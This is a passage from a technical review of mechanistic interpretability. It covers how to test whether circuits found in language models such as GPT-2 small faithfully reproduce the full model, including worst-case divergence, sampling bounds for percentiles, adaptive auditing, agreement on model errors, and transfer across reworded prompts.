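The any-patch results have a more serious problem, because for some pairs either the listed divergence or the listed output must be wrong. In one of the ten worst IOI pairs, Allison and Kevin go to a school and Kevin gives a necklace. The listed divergence is 13.50, which is all but impossible when the network and the circuit both have "Allison" as their top token. The top token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 50,000, so it can add at most ln 50,000, or about 10.8, to the divergence. Tokens to which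 the network gives very low probability can't plausibly supply the rest. In one greater-than pair, the network's and the circuit's logits differ by only 0.02 for "95" and 0.24 for "97", but the listed divergence is 5.18. The matched lists contain no such conflicts between divergence and output, so the matched figures are better evidence.

### Patterns among the worst cases

In the worst matched IOI pair on the list, Stephen and Jacob "had a lot of fun at the house" and then "Jacob gave a necklace to". In the patch input, Jacob and Kelly have fun at the house and Adam gives the necklace. The correct continuation is "Stephen". The most likely tokens and their logits are as follows.

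| Rank | Full network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stephen (17.77) | Jacob (20.96) |
| 2 | the (14.43) | the (14.43) |
| 3 | his (14.32) | his (14.27) |

The network makes "Stephen" about 28 times as likely as "the". The circuit has almost the same logits for "the" and "his", but it makes "Jacob" nearly 700 times as likely as "the". "Stephen" is not among the circuit's top three tokens, so its logit is at most 14.27, which makes it at least 800 times less likely than "Jacob". Most of the divergence of 7.07 comes from "Stephen".

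The circuit is supposed to find the repeated name and avoid it, but here it confidently outputs that name. The patch input is probably not the cause, even though Jacob appears in it too, and only once. The circuit outputs the giver's name in all ten of the listed pairs, and in seven of them that name does not occur in the patch input. Most likely, parts of the network outside the circuit also help to suppress the repeated name. The ablation may also account for some of the gap. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to small changes in how researchers ablate.

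Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect romantic gifts because many of the worst IOI sentences involve a kiss or a necklace. In the any-patch list, six of the ten pairs have one of these gifts, but four of the six share a single sentence, in which Justin gives Erica a kiss. The matched list has ten different sentences, and seven mention a kiss or a necklace. If the object made no difference, a list of ten would include seven or more such sentences only about 0.4 percent of the time.

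That figure overstates the evidence, because the researchers chose the grouping after seeing the worst cases. Other groupings look just as striking. For example, Rachel is the giver in four of the ten matched sentences. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso checked the pattern beyond the ten worst pairs by grouping the million any-patch pairs by object and place. In the highest percentiles, the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces, but also on some other objects and some combinations of object and place. Each object had only about 125 clean sentences, so a few of them could determine its highest percentiles. A more direct test would change only the object in each sentence, say from "kiss" to "drink".

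The two IOI lists also differ in wording. The two people always "went to" a place in the any-patch list and always "had a lot of fun at" one in the matched list. The two samples may therefore have used different templates. If so, the patch inputs alone don't explain the gap between their scores.

For the docstring task, seven of the ten worst any-patch pairs share a patch input, a function called "image" whose arguments include "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit's top token is "file", which does not occur in the clean input. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso conclude that components outside the circuit matter a lot for the task, perhaps only on certain inputs.

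This pattern does not recur in the matched list, where the circuit repeats an argument that the documentation has already described in six of the ten pairs. In one pair, the documentation has covered "file" and "server", and the network correctly continues with "values", but the circuit outputs "server" again. The researchers could not statistically confirm any hypothesis about which docstring inputs the circuit handles badly.

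The greater-than circuit's worst any-patch cases were foreseeable. Eight of the ten involve a dispute that began in 1694, after which only the endings 95 to 99 make sense. The patch years all end in 01, which leaves 98 sensible endings. Suppose that the network spreads its probability evenly over the sensible endings. If the activations from the patch input took over completely, the divergence would be

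$$\sum_{i=95}^{99} \frac{1}{5}\,\ln\frac{1/5}{1/98} = \ln\frac{98}{5} \approx 3.0$$

For a start year ending in 05, the same calculation gives ln(98/94), or about 0.04. A circuit that lets through some influence from the patch input should therefore do worst on late start years. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found this pattern when they grouped all the inputs by year. The calculation doesn't explain why the maximum is as large as 5.31.

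In the matched design, the worst start years are 1520, 1580 and 1680. For 1520, the network's top endings are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. All six are valid, and the divergence is only 0.60. The network seems to give round numbers more probability, and the circuit doesn't reproduce this. A claim that the circuit predicts the network's top token would fail on this input, even though a claim with a KL tolerance of 1 would hold across the whole sample.

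### How many draws a percentile needs

Sampling can support a firm claim about a percentile, and the number of draws required is surprisingly small. Suppose a tester draws $n$ pairs independently and records the largest divergence. This value lies below the true 95th percentile only if all $n$ draws do, which happens with probability $0.95^n$. Writing $x_p$ for the divergence below which a fraction $p$ of all pairs lie, the general result is

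$$\Pr(\text{largest of } n \text{ draws} \ge x_p) = 1 - p^n$$

For 59 draws and $p = 0.95$ this is $1 - 0.95^{59}$, or about 95 percent. If the largest of 59 divergences is 2, the tester can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of all pairs have a divergence of 2 or less. Reaching the same confidence for the 99th percentile takes 299 draws, and reaching it for the 99.9th percentile takes 2,995.

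The largest draw is a safe upper bound on the percentile but often a loose one. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version that uses a lower-ranked draw. The tester sorts the $n$ divergences and picks a small margin $\epsilon$. The bound $\hat{x}_p$ is the value at rank $k = \lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$, counted from the smallest. It is too low only if at least $k$ of the draws fall below the true percentile, so

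$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = \Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(n,p) \le k-1\big)$$

With a margin of 4 percentage points and 59 draws, $k$ is 59, which again selects the largest draw. To use the sample's 96th percentile as a bound on the true 95th with the same confidence, the tester needs 1,282 draws. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also derive two simpler formulas from standard inequalities, but these require more draws than necessary. In the 59-draw case, one requires 122 and the other 937.

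Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso report that they drew their million matched pairs independently, which allows much stronger statements. The 99.99th percentile of divergence in the matched IOI sample was 5.34, so at least 99.9 percent of all matched pairs almost certainly have a divergence of 5.34 or less.

No sample puts a similar limit on the maximum. If one pair in a million is a counterexample, a million independent draws will miss it 37 percent of the time. Failures missing from the sample could have any divergence. The observed maximum also varies between samples, which may be why the worst matched pairs on the paper's lists have smaller divergences than the maxima in its table.

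Another problem with the any-patch design is that its million pairs are not independent. Each patch input appears in 1,000 pairs, so one unusual input can affect 1,000 results, as the "image" function did in the docstring test. If the researchers had not happened to draw that function, seven of the ten worst pairs would have been missing from the sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating the million pairs as only 1,000 independent ones, which they consider cautious. The sample's 96th percentile is then an upper bound on the true 95th percentile with about 92 percent confidence, and its 99.5th is an upper bound on the true 99th with about 93 percent confidence.

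A strictly independent sample would use each clean input and each patch input only once. This would leave most combinations untested, so it could miss the rare bad combination that a worst-case test is meant to find. Crossing the inputs is a sensible way to find failures, but because the pairs share inputs, it gives a poor estimate of how common those failures are.

### When earlier results guide the search

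The percentile formula also assumes that the tester fixes the sampling method and the number of draws in advance. A tester who wants to find failures would rather use the early results to decide what to try next, for example by testing more kiss sentences if the first few do badly. But the results then no longer represent the original distribution, so the guarantee about its percentiles no longer holds. A search that settles on the wrong part of the scope may record 59 good results in a row while most of the failures are elsewhere.

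Deciding when to stop based on the results can mislead even if every draw is random. Suppose 10 percent of pairs exceed the tolerance. A fixed sample of 59 has only a 0.2 percent chance of containing none of them. But a tester who keeps drawing until 59 good results come in a row will eventually get them, and could then report what looks like good evidence.

A counterexample refutes a universal claim however the tester found it, so it does not depend on any of these assumptions. The sampling matters only when the tester draws conclusions from finding no counterexamples or from counting them.

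In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) describe a test that remains valid when the tester uses earlier results to choose inputs and decide when to stop. They designed it for the accuracy of AI systems, but it needs only a score for each input, so it could also record whether a circuit stays within its tolerance. The test's hypothesis is that the system does not perform badly on any sizeable group of inputs. For a circuit, the hypothesis could be that it stays within tolerance at least 95 percent of the time in every group that makes up at least 5 percent of the inputs.

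The test works like a series of bets against this hypothesis. The tester starts with a stake of 1, picks a group, draws a random input from it and multiplies the stake by a number that depends on the result:

$$\text{stake}_t = \text{stake}_{t-1} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{result}_t \text{ if the success rate is } 0.80)}{\Pr(\text{result}_t \text{ if the success rate is } 0.95)}$$

The 0.80 is the tester's guess at the weak group's success rate. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.20/0.05, which is 4, and each success multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If the hypothesis is true, no bet has a positive expected profit, so the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. This holds whichever groups the tester picks and whenever the tester stops. The tester can therefore reject the hypothesis at the 5 percent level if the stake reaches 20. Three failures and six successes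 would be enough, since $4^3 \times 0.84^6$ is about 23.

Statisticians call such a running stake an e-process. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) distinguishes two guarantees for an e-process. Plain anytime validity lets the tester stop at any point but assumes that the source of the data stays fixed. Adaptive anytime validity also lets the source change during the test. A search that moves from basketball sentences to kiss sentences because of what it has found needs the adaptive guarantee.

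Zhou and colleagues tested their method on a language model system that extracts social information, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system's output matched human annotations 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across categories. An automated tester that learned from earlier results, but was not given the categories, tended to concentrate on those with lower agreement. In a separate simulation, a tester given the fault's location could demonstrate the fault with 15 to 25 observations.

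Passing such a test is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues test a second hypothesis, that the tester's strategy will find a weak group within a set budget of inputs. If this hypothesis is rejected, the system has passed that particular audit. They prove that, before the budget runs out, a valid procedure's chance of declaring a deserved pass cannot exceed its permitted error rate, because a tester who learns from earlier results might still find a weak group later. In their simulations, faulty systems often passed when the strategy was fixed in advance. A pass indicates that the whole system is sound only if the budget is large and the strategy would eventually find any weak group that exists.

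The method concerns groups of inputs above a minimum size, not single counterexamples. The minimum was 5 percent in the experiments. Kiss sentences would qualify under that minimum, since they make up an eighth of the IOI inputs, but one strange sentence would not.

Zhou and colleagues point out that unrestricted adaptive sampling can't be used to estimate an average. If the tester records the probability of choosing each input, the analysis can correct for the uneven sampling. An input ten times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling counts for a tenth as much. *CELEUS* (2026) builds intervals for a language model's average loss that remain valid when a predictor that needs less compute selects the most informative test items. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar aim for a model's average score on a fixed benchmark, and mentions an argument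 that uniform sampling may do about as well. In principle, the same methods could estimate a circuit's mean divergence during a search that favours difficult inputs.

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera) uses e-processes to test whether ablating a feature affects the network's behaviour, correcting for testing many features at once. Of 89 candidate features for IOI in GPT-2 small, six passed, and published descriptions of five of the six fit the task. An established alternative method found none on the same data. A pass supports a causal role for the feature in the task, but it does not limit how badly an explanation built from such features could fail on a single sentence. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) adds that ablation alone does not show what other interventions on a feature would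 do.

### Worst-case scores in circuit discovery

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proposed using their scores to find better circuits as well as test existing ones. An automatic method could search for a circuit with a low 99th percentile or maximum score instead of a low average. They expected this to produce more robust circuits and perhaps improve the average too, but left the experiment to future work.

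Circuit discovery still relies mainly on averages. Zhang and colleagues cite the study, but the two discovery methods they ran on IOI and docstring, ACDC and EAP-IG, used KL divergence from the full network as their objective. ACDC intervenes on connections one at a time, while EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection, usually averaging the estimates over many inputs.

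Average KL divergence is a flawed objective even for someone who cares only about typical behaviour. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size on IOI, docstring, greater-than and a task about acronyms. They scored each circuit by its average KL divergence on 100 prompts, then measured how often it gave the network's answer (or, for greater-than, a valid year) on 100 other prompts. Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the circuit with the lower KL divergence did worse on the new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method.

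Both of these measures are averages, so the result doesn't show that a worst-case objective would choose better circuits. The published IOI circuit gave the network's answer on 99 percent of the new prompts. This is compatible with what uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in the matched design, because the sentences on which the circuit confidently outputs the giver's name could easily be among the remaining 1 percent.

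A worst-case objective would make the choice of measure more important, because the search would concentrate on the inputs with the most extreme scores. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show how this could go wrong in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They use the rescaled faithfulness score, which divides the circuit's effect on the output by the network's effect, and call the score's distance from 1 the circuit's unfaithfulness. If the network's effect on some sentence is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the unfaithfulness is 20, although the two effects differ by only 0.20.

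Wu and colleagues found that this accounts for most of the extreme scores in their experiments. When GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject, one sentence had an unfaithfulness of about 20 while most others scored low, even though the researchers had found a separate circuit for each sentence. Sentences on which the network's effect was close to zero tended to have the worst ratios but the smallest absolute gaps. Wu and colleagues conclude that large variation between sentences is mostly benign.

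Their argument doesn't explain the IOI failures. KL divergence isn't divided by the size of the network's effect, and in the matched list the network gives the right name a clearly higher probability than the wrong one, while the circuit gives the wrong name a much higher probability. But the argument is a good reason not to use the worst normalized score as an objective, because a search for circuits would then focus on sentences where the network gives the two names almost equal probability. A high percentile of the KL divergence would be a safer objective, and steadier than the maximum, which depends on a single pair.

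Two papers from 2026 build guarantees into circuit discovery. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method that can be added to any discovery algorithm and guarantees dataset-level stability. The method leaves out components it can't make a stable decision about. This makes the choice of components more reliable, but it doesn't limit the divergence on the worst input.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to the proposal of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso. Its discovery algorithm accepts a circuit only if a proof shows that the circuit's logits stay within a set tolerance of the network's for every input in a small region around the given inputs. The paper compares this with a version that checks the tolerance only on sampled inputs. The version with proofs was slower, but all of its circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, while a much lower share of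 the sampling version's circuits did. Circuits from the two versions were about the same size.

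## Testing circuits on the model's mistakes and on reworded prompts

A reasonable circuit agrees with the model on most randomly sampled inputs. Researchers can find disagreements more efficiently, still without an optimizer, by choosing ordinary inputs on which the two are likely to disagree. Prompts that the model gets wrong are good candidates, because researchers usually find circuits by asking which components help the model answer correctly. Prompts that pose the same task in a form the researchers did not use to find the circuit are also good candidates.

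### Agreement on errors

Zhang and colleagues sort test prompts by whether the full model answers correctly, and measure a circuit's agreement with the model separately on each group. Let $y(x)$ be the right answer to prompt $x$, and let $\hat{y}_M(x)$ and $\hat{y}_C(x)$ be the answers that the model and the circuit rank highest among a fixed list of candidates. Correct agreement and error agreement are then

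$$A_{\text{ok}} = \Pr(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = \Pr(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \ne y)$$

A circuit matches an error only if it gives the same wrong answer as the model. IOI has only two possible answers, the two names, so a circuit that doesn't match an error must have given the right answer. A program that always named the recipient would have a correct agreement of 100 percent and an error agreement of 0 percent.

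GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 generated IOI prompts wrong. Zhang and colleagues ran four circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 that the model got right. The first is the published circuit of 26 heads, and the second and third were found by ACDC and EAP-IG. The fourth comes from Edge Pruning, which trains a gate on every connection and closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output close to the model's. All three automated methods searched for circuits that match the model's full output distribution, including on prompts where the model is wrong.

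| IOI circuit | Faithfulness (mean ablation) | Correct / error agreement, mean ablation | Correct / error agreement, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% / 15.2% | 91.2% / 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% / 11.8% | 91.5% / 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% / 41.7% | 97.8% / 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% / 11.4% | 93.7% / 17.6% |

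Under mean ablation, the circuits reproduce 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the model's correct choices but only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its errors. The EAP-IG circuit reproduces the most errors, but it keeps about a fifth of all the connections in GPT-2 small.

The published circuit's average score is high because the model rarely makes errors. If the model's logit difference were −1 on every error and the circuit's were +1, errors on 0.9 percent of prompts would raise the circuit's average by only 0.018, or about half a percent of the model's usual 3.56. The circuit's overall agreement with the model, about 98.8 percent, is no more informative, because a program that always names the recipient would reach 99.1 percent.

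About 750 of the 884 errors are counterexamples to the claim that the circuit reproduces the model's choice of name on every IOI prompt. The circuit does far better on prompts that the model gets right, but a claim restricted to those prompts can't help anyone predict when the model will fail.

### Close calls and scoring rules

One possible explanation is that the model only barely prefers the wrong name when it makes an error, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit is enough to reverse the choice. To test this, Zhang and colleagues looked for a match for each error: a prompt the model answered correctly, with the same gap between its top two candidates to within 0.1 logits. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors.

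The gap remained. Under mean ablation, the published circuit matched the model on 94.9 percent of the paired correct prompts and 14.8 percent of the paired errors. It therefore picked the wrong name on 5.1 percent of the close calls that the model gets right and 14.8 percent of those that the model gets wrong. Under resample ablation, it picked the wrong name on 28.7 and 40.0 percent, respectively. So the circuit matches more of the model's errors under resample ablation mostly because it is more likely to pick the wrong name on any close call.

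The set of errors also depends on how researchers score the model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, counted an answer as correct only if the model's most likely continuation began with the recipient's name. By this rule, GPT-2 small was right on 79.7 percent of 300 IOI prompts. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys" and on 7.5 percent of the rest. The keys are not among the eight gifts in the standard dataset. A continuation such as "the" counts as a failure even if the model ranks the recipient above the giver, so many of these failures may be unrelated to how the model chooses between the names.

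Moghadasi and Ghaderi also tried to explain the failures, but their tests did not support the explanation. The sparse autoencoder feature most strongly associated with failure had a description about cryptographic keys and was active almost only on the "keys" prompts, which suggested that the model was confusing two senses of the word. But when they removed the feature's contribution, the number of correct answers on those 45 prompts fell from three to two. They then repeated the analysis on five randomly generated sets of prompts. The "keys" prompts failed at least 75 percent of the time in every set, but this feature had the strongest association with failure in only one.

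### Tasks on which the model often fails

The model errs much more often on the docstring task, getting 3,536 of 10,000 prompts wrong. There are 14 candidate answers, so a circuit can also miss an error by giving a different wrong answer. Under mean ablation, the four circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested scored as follows.

| Docstring circuit | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
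|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 8 heads | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| ACDC, 52 edges | 0.990 | 74.8% | 37.2% |
| ACDC, 129 edges | 0.729 | 67.7% | 53.3% |
| EAP-IG, 500 edges | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

Only the EAP-IG circuit matches the model's errors more often than its correct answers, and the difference is slight. It also has the worst faithfulness score, and across the four circuits, error agreement rises as faithfulness falls. Four circuits are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible reason is that the faithfulness score measures support for the right answer, while a circuit that reproduces the model's errors has to support wrong answers on a third of the prompts.

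The exception depends partly on the ablation method. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ablated outputs with constants trained to make the circuit match the model as closely as possible, the EAP-IG circuit's correct agreement rose to 89.9 percent and its error agreement fell to 60.0 percent.

They also tested EAP-IG circuits on tasks from the MIB benchmark, including multiple-choice science questions. Google's Gemma-2 2B got 38 percent of the harder questions wrong in the set used to find its circuit. A circuit with 1 percent of the model's connections reproduced 80.3 percent of the model's correct choices but only 54.4 percent of its errors. A shortage of errors during the circuit search therefore can't be the only cause of the gap.

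On these questions, however, close calls explain more of the gap than they do in IOI. A circuit with 2 percent of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B agreed with the model on 80.0 percent of the harder questions the model answered correctly, but on only 46.7 percent of those where the model's choice was about as close as in its errors. The circuit agreed with the model on 54.9 percent of the errors, so on comparable questions it was no worse at reproducing errors than correct answers. At several sizes, Gemma's circuits for the easier questions still had gaps of 15 to 21 points after matching.

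### Cheap ways to match more errors

Zhang and colleagues tried to make circuits reproduce more of the model's errors by giving errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI. Average agreement with the model's errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but agreement with its correct choices fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent. On 100,000 ordinary prompts, this would recover about 245 errors and lose about 7,600 correct choices. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct prompts gave similar results, with 44.2 percent agreement on errors and 91.4 percent on correct choices.

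Another approach keeps the circuit unchanged and takes the replacement values for ablated components from prompts that the model gets wrong. This also raised error agreement. But adding a constant to the giver's logit reproduced at least as many errors and lowered correct agreement by about as much. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about which prompts the model gets wrong. It changes the circuit's answer to the wrong name only when the two names' logits are close.

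Such a correction can improve both scores. For the smaller Qwen-2.5 model on the harder science questions, adding a fitted constant to each answer letter's logit raised error agreement from 38.5 to 62.8 percent and correct agreement from 59.3 to 70.3 percent. The model is probably biased towards some letters, and the circuit had lost that bias. The constants restore the bias but don't identify the components that produce it.

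### Repairing the IOI circuit

To find out whether the published IOI circuit was missing real computation, Zhang and colleagues searched for components to add to it. The circuit uses each head only at particular positions, such as the last word or the second mention of the giver. With 144 heads and 25 kinds of position, there were 3,574 possible additions. At each step, the search used gradients to shortlist additions, ran the promising combinations on every training prompt, and kept the one with the highest value of

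$$J(C) = A_{\text{err}}(C) - 8\,\big[A_{\text{ok}}(C_0) - A_{\text{ok}}(C) - 0.005\big]_+ - \lambda P(C)$$

Here $C_0$ is the published circuit, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turns negative values into zero, so the middle term penalises only a loss of correct agreement beyond half a percentage point. $P(C)$ is the average number of extra head outputs on a prompt, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one.

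The final version of the circuit adds 63 head-position pairs to the original 26. In a test on 26,000 new prompts, the model got 225 wrong. The original circuit reproduced 14.2 percent of these errors, and the final version reproduces 75.1 percent, or 137 more. The share of the model's correct choices that the circuit reproduces fell from 99.34 to 98.93 percent, a loss of 106. These changes nearly cancel, so the circuit's overall agreement with the model rose only from 98.6 to 98.7 percent.

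Two controls suggest that the choice of components matters. Random additions with a similar structure gave error agreements between 17 and 41 percent. A constant added to the giver's logit, set to lower correct agreement about as much as the repair did, gave an error agreement of only 20.4 percent. The repair also improved the circuit under resample ablation, which the researchers had not used in the search. There, error agreement rose from 40.9 to 60.9 percent and correct agreement from 91.4 to 97.7 percent. The main weakness is that on another 5,200 prompts the repair lowered correct agreement by 0.85 points, more than the half-point the researchers had allowed.

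The added components also help explain the errors. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, Courtney gives a bone, and the model wrongly continues with "Courtney". The published account has no role for the bone, but some of the restored heads carry information about the object to the S-Inhibition heads, which normally steer attention away from the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues took the altered output of the S-Inhibition heads in the repaired circuit and fed it to the name-copying heads in the published one. This change alone made the published circuit reproduce 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors.

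They then replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with information from the same sentence with a snack as the object. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they held the S-Inhibition heads' output fixed during the swap, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through those heads. The swap changed only the object information, so it is much better evidence that objects matter than the kisses and necklaces among the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found. It doesn't show what about a bone misleads the model.

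Another missing computation involves five heads in the first layer that alter how the model represents the recipient's name. Restoring their effect on how later heads look up that name reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. The repaired circuit still fails to reproduce 56 of the 225 errors, and the work covers only one circuit for one task.

### More mentions of the recipient

Rewording a prompt can reveal flaws in a proposed circuit even when the model still answers correctly. In an early example, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the published IOI circuit on 200 prompts of each of three forms (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). The ordinary form mentions the recipient once. The second adds a short sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary was happy", before John hands over a drink, and the third adds another sentence about Mary. Both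 longer forms repeat the recipient's name, as do the passages that Wang and colleagues had written to confuse GPT-2 small.

| Mentions of the recipient | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The written explanation leaves no name to output when both names repeat. The model still prefers Mary, though less strongly with each mention. The circuit's preference for Mary stays strong, so its behaviour matches neither the model's nor the explanation.

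Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. Some heads detect repeated names, and the circuit keeps their output only at the giver's second mention. Mean ablation overwrites their output at Mary's second mention, so later heads get no signal that her name is repeated too. One S-Inhibition head attends about equally to both repeated names in the full model but much more to the giver's name in the circuit, which makes the task artificially easy.

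Restoring ten connections from Mary's second mention brought the ratio down to 0.765. For the prompts with three mentions, restoring twenty connections gave a ratio of 0.778. Both new circuits use the same 26 heads, so Nainani and colleagues' conclusion that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well is fair for the heads. But the published claim also specifies where each head acts, and that part fails on these prompts.

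### Circuits found on one wording and tested on another

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran a much larger test of the same kind. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and remembering which object is in which box. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5 percent of the model's connections, then tested each circuit on other variants of the same task. They did this in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

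Let $f(C_i, D_j)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit found on variant $i$ when tested on variant $j$. The shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the variation expected from the choice of test prompts. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither.

Part of the IOI table for GPT-2 small shows how to read these counts. The "letters" variant replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", the "extra sentence" variant mentions the recipient a second time, and the "three people" variant has two givers.

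| Circuit found on | Two names | Letters | Extra sentence | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Letters | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Extra sentence | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Three people | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Two names, giver mentioned first | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

In all three models, the circuit for names does clearly worse on the prompts with letters, and vice versa. This is the most consistent evidence that a model handles two versions of a task differently. The other pairs that fail in both directions are one more IOI pair and three pairs of box prompts that ask about different positions in the list.

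In the bottom row, the circuit found on prompts that mention the giver first scores higher on the two-name, extra-sentence and three-person prompts than the circuits found on those prompts. On the extra-sentence prompts it scores 0.89, compared with 0.56 for their own circuit. A low score can therefore mean that EAP-IG found a poor circuit rather than that the model uses a different mechanism. The allowance for chance doesn't cover this, because it reflects variation in the test prompts but not in the circuits that EAP-IG would find on a new set of prompts.

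The size of a failure matters too. In one of the Qwen models, the circuit for the first item in a list of eight fails seriously on prompts about the last item, scoring 0.27 where the last item's own circuit scores 0.93. On the addition task, by contrast, transfer is nearly perfect. No shortfall is larger than about 0.03, whether the prompt reads "10 + 50 =" or asks the question in words. Yet two of the five addition pairs count as failing in one direction, because the task has so little random variation.

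The rule also passes circuits that favour the right answer too strongly, because they have no shortfall. For example, the Qwen circuit found on lists of eight items scores 1.98 on lists of two, meaning it favours the right answer about twice as strongly as the model does. The IOI circuit's ratio of 2.586 on prompts with three mentions would also pass. Some of the 43 pairs that transferred in both directions may therefore include circuits that reproduce the model badly.

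Rai and colleagues also found that one circuit can contain two separate mechanisms. In Llama-3.1 8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Fifteen percent of its connections were also in the addition circuit but not the box circuit, and 55 percent were in the box circuit but not the addition circuit. A high average score on a mixed dataset therefore does not rule out that the model uses separate mechanisms for different inputs.

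Other studies compare the circuits directly. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in a task about matching verbs to subjects. In GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups according to their template, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues suggest that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of templates is unlimited. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2's IOI circuits depend heavily on which name comes first, while those of Pythia, a family of openly available models, depend more on small changes in wording.

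Not every rewording has such an effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment on prompts that ask a model to rate text. On one task, the circuit found with a reworded instruction shared 74.9 percent of its connections with the original circuit. Circuits found on two halves of the same data shared only 65 to 70 percent, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than new data would have.

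Overlap between circuits is an indirect test of a mechanism claim. The circuits that Rai and colleagues found for adding two numbers and three numbers share only 36 percent of their connections, but the two perform equally well on both kinds of sum. To refute a claim about one of these circuits, a tester would have to run the circuit and find a prompt on which its output differs from the model's.

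### An account built to cover errors

Some researchers start from the model's mistakes. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) asked why language models close the wrong number of parentheses in code. A prompt ending in "print(str(str(123" needs three closing parentheses, which the models represent as a single token. The seven models they studied made no errors when the prompt needed one or two closing parentheses, but most did badly when it needed three or four. All four GPT-2 models got every four-parenthesis prompt wrong.

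The researchers measured what each attention head and neuron contributes directly to the logits of the four possible answers, rather than tracing a whole circuit. Most components that were accurate for one number of parentheses were unreliable for the others, and many raised the logits of right and wrong answers together. A few were much more reliable. One head in CodeLlama-7b, a model for writing code, favoured the right token almost every time, while the full model averaged 96 percent accuracy. According to this account, the models contain reliable components, but the unreliable ones together outweigh them.

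If the account is right, strengthening the reliable heads should remove the errors. Multiplying the output of ten heads by a constant of at most 2 raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on four parentheses from 0 to about 100 percent. Similar changes worked in the other models, except for GPT-2 small on four parentheses. Strengthening heads chosen from conventional circuits worked about as well in the larger models but generally not in the smaller ones. When the researchers strengthened five such circuit heads in GPT-2 Medium alongside the ten reliable ones, accuracy fell from about 100 to 4 percent.

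This explains errors that a circuit built only around correct answers would probably miss, and the intervention supports the explanation. But correcting an error is easier than reproducing it, and the researchers did not run the selected components alone to check whether they give the same wrong token as the model. A successful correction also does not identify a single mechanism, since in Pythia-6.9b two sets of four heads with no head in common each raised accuracy to about 100 percent.

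The GPT-2 failures on four parentheses would also be a weak test of error agreement. The prompts differ only in the number inside the parentheses, and the models fail on all of them, so an explanation doesn't have to predict which prompts will fail. CodeLlama's occasional errors would be a harder test, because an explanation would have to separate them from the nearly identical prompts that the model gets right.

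## Optimizing inputs against sparse autoencoder features

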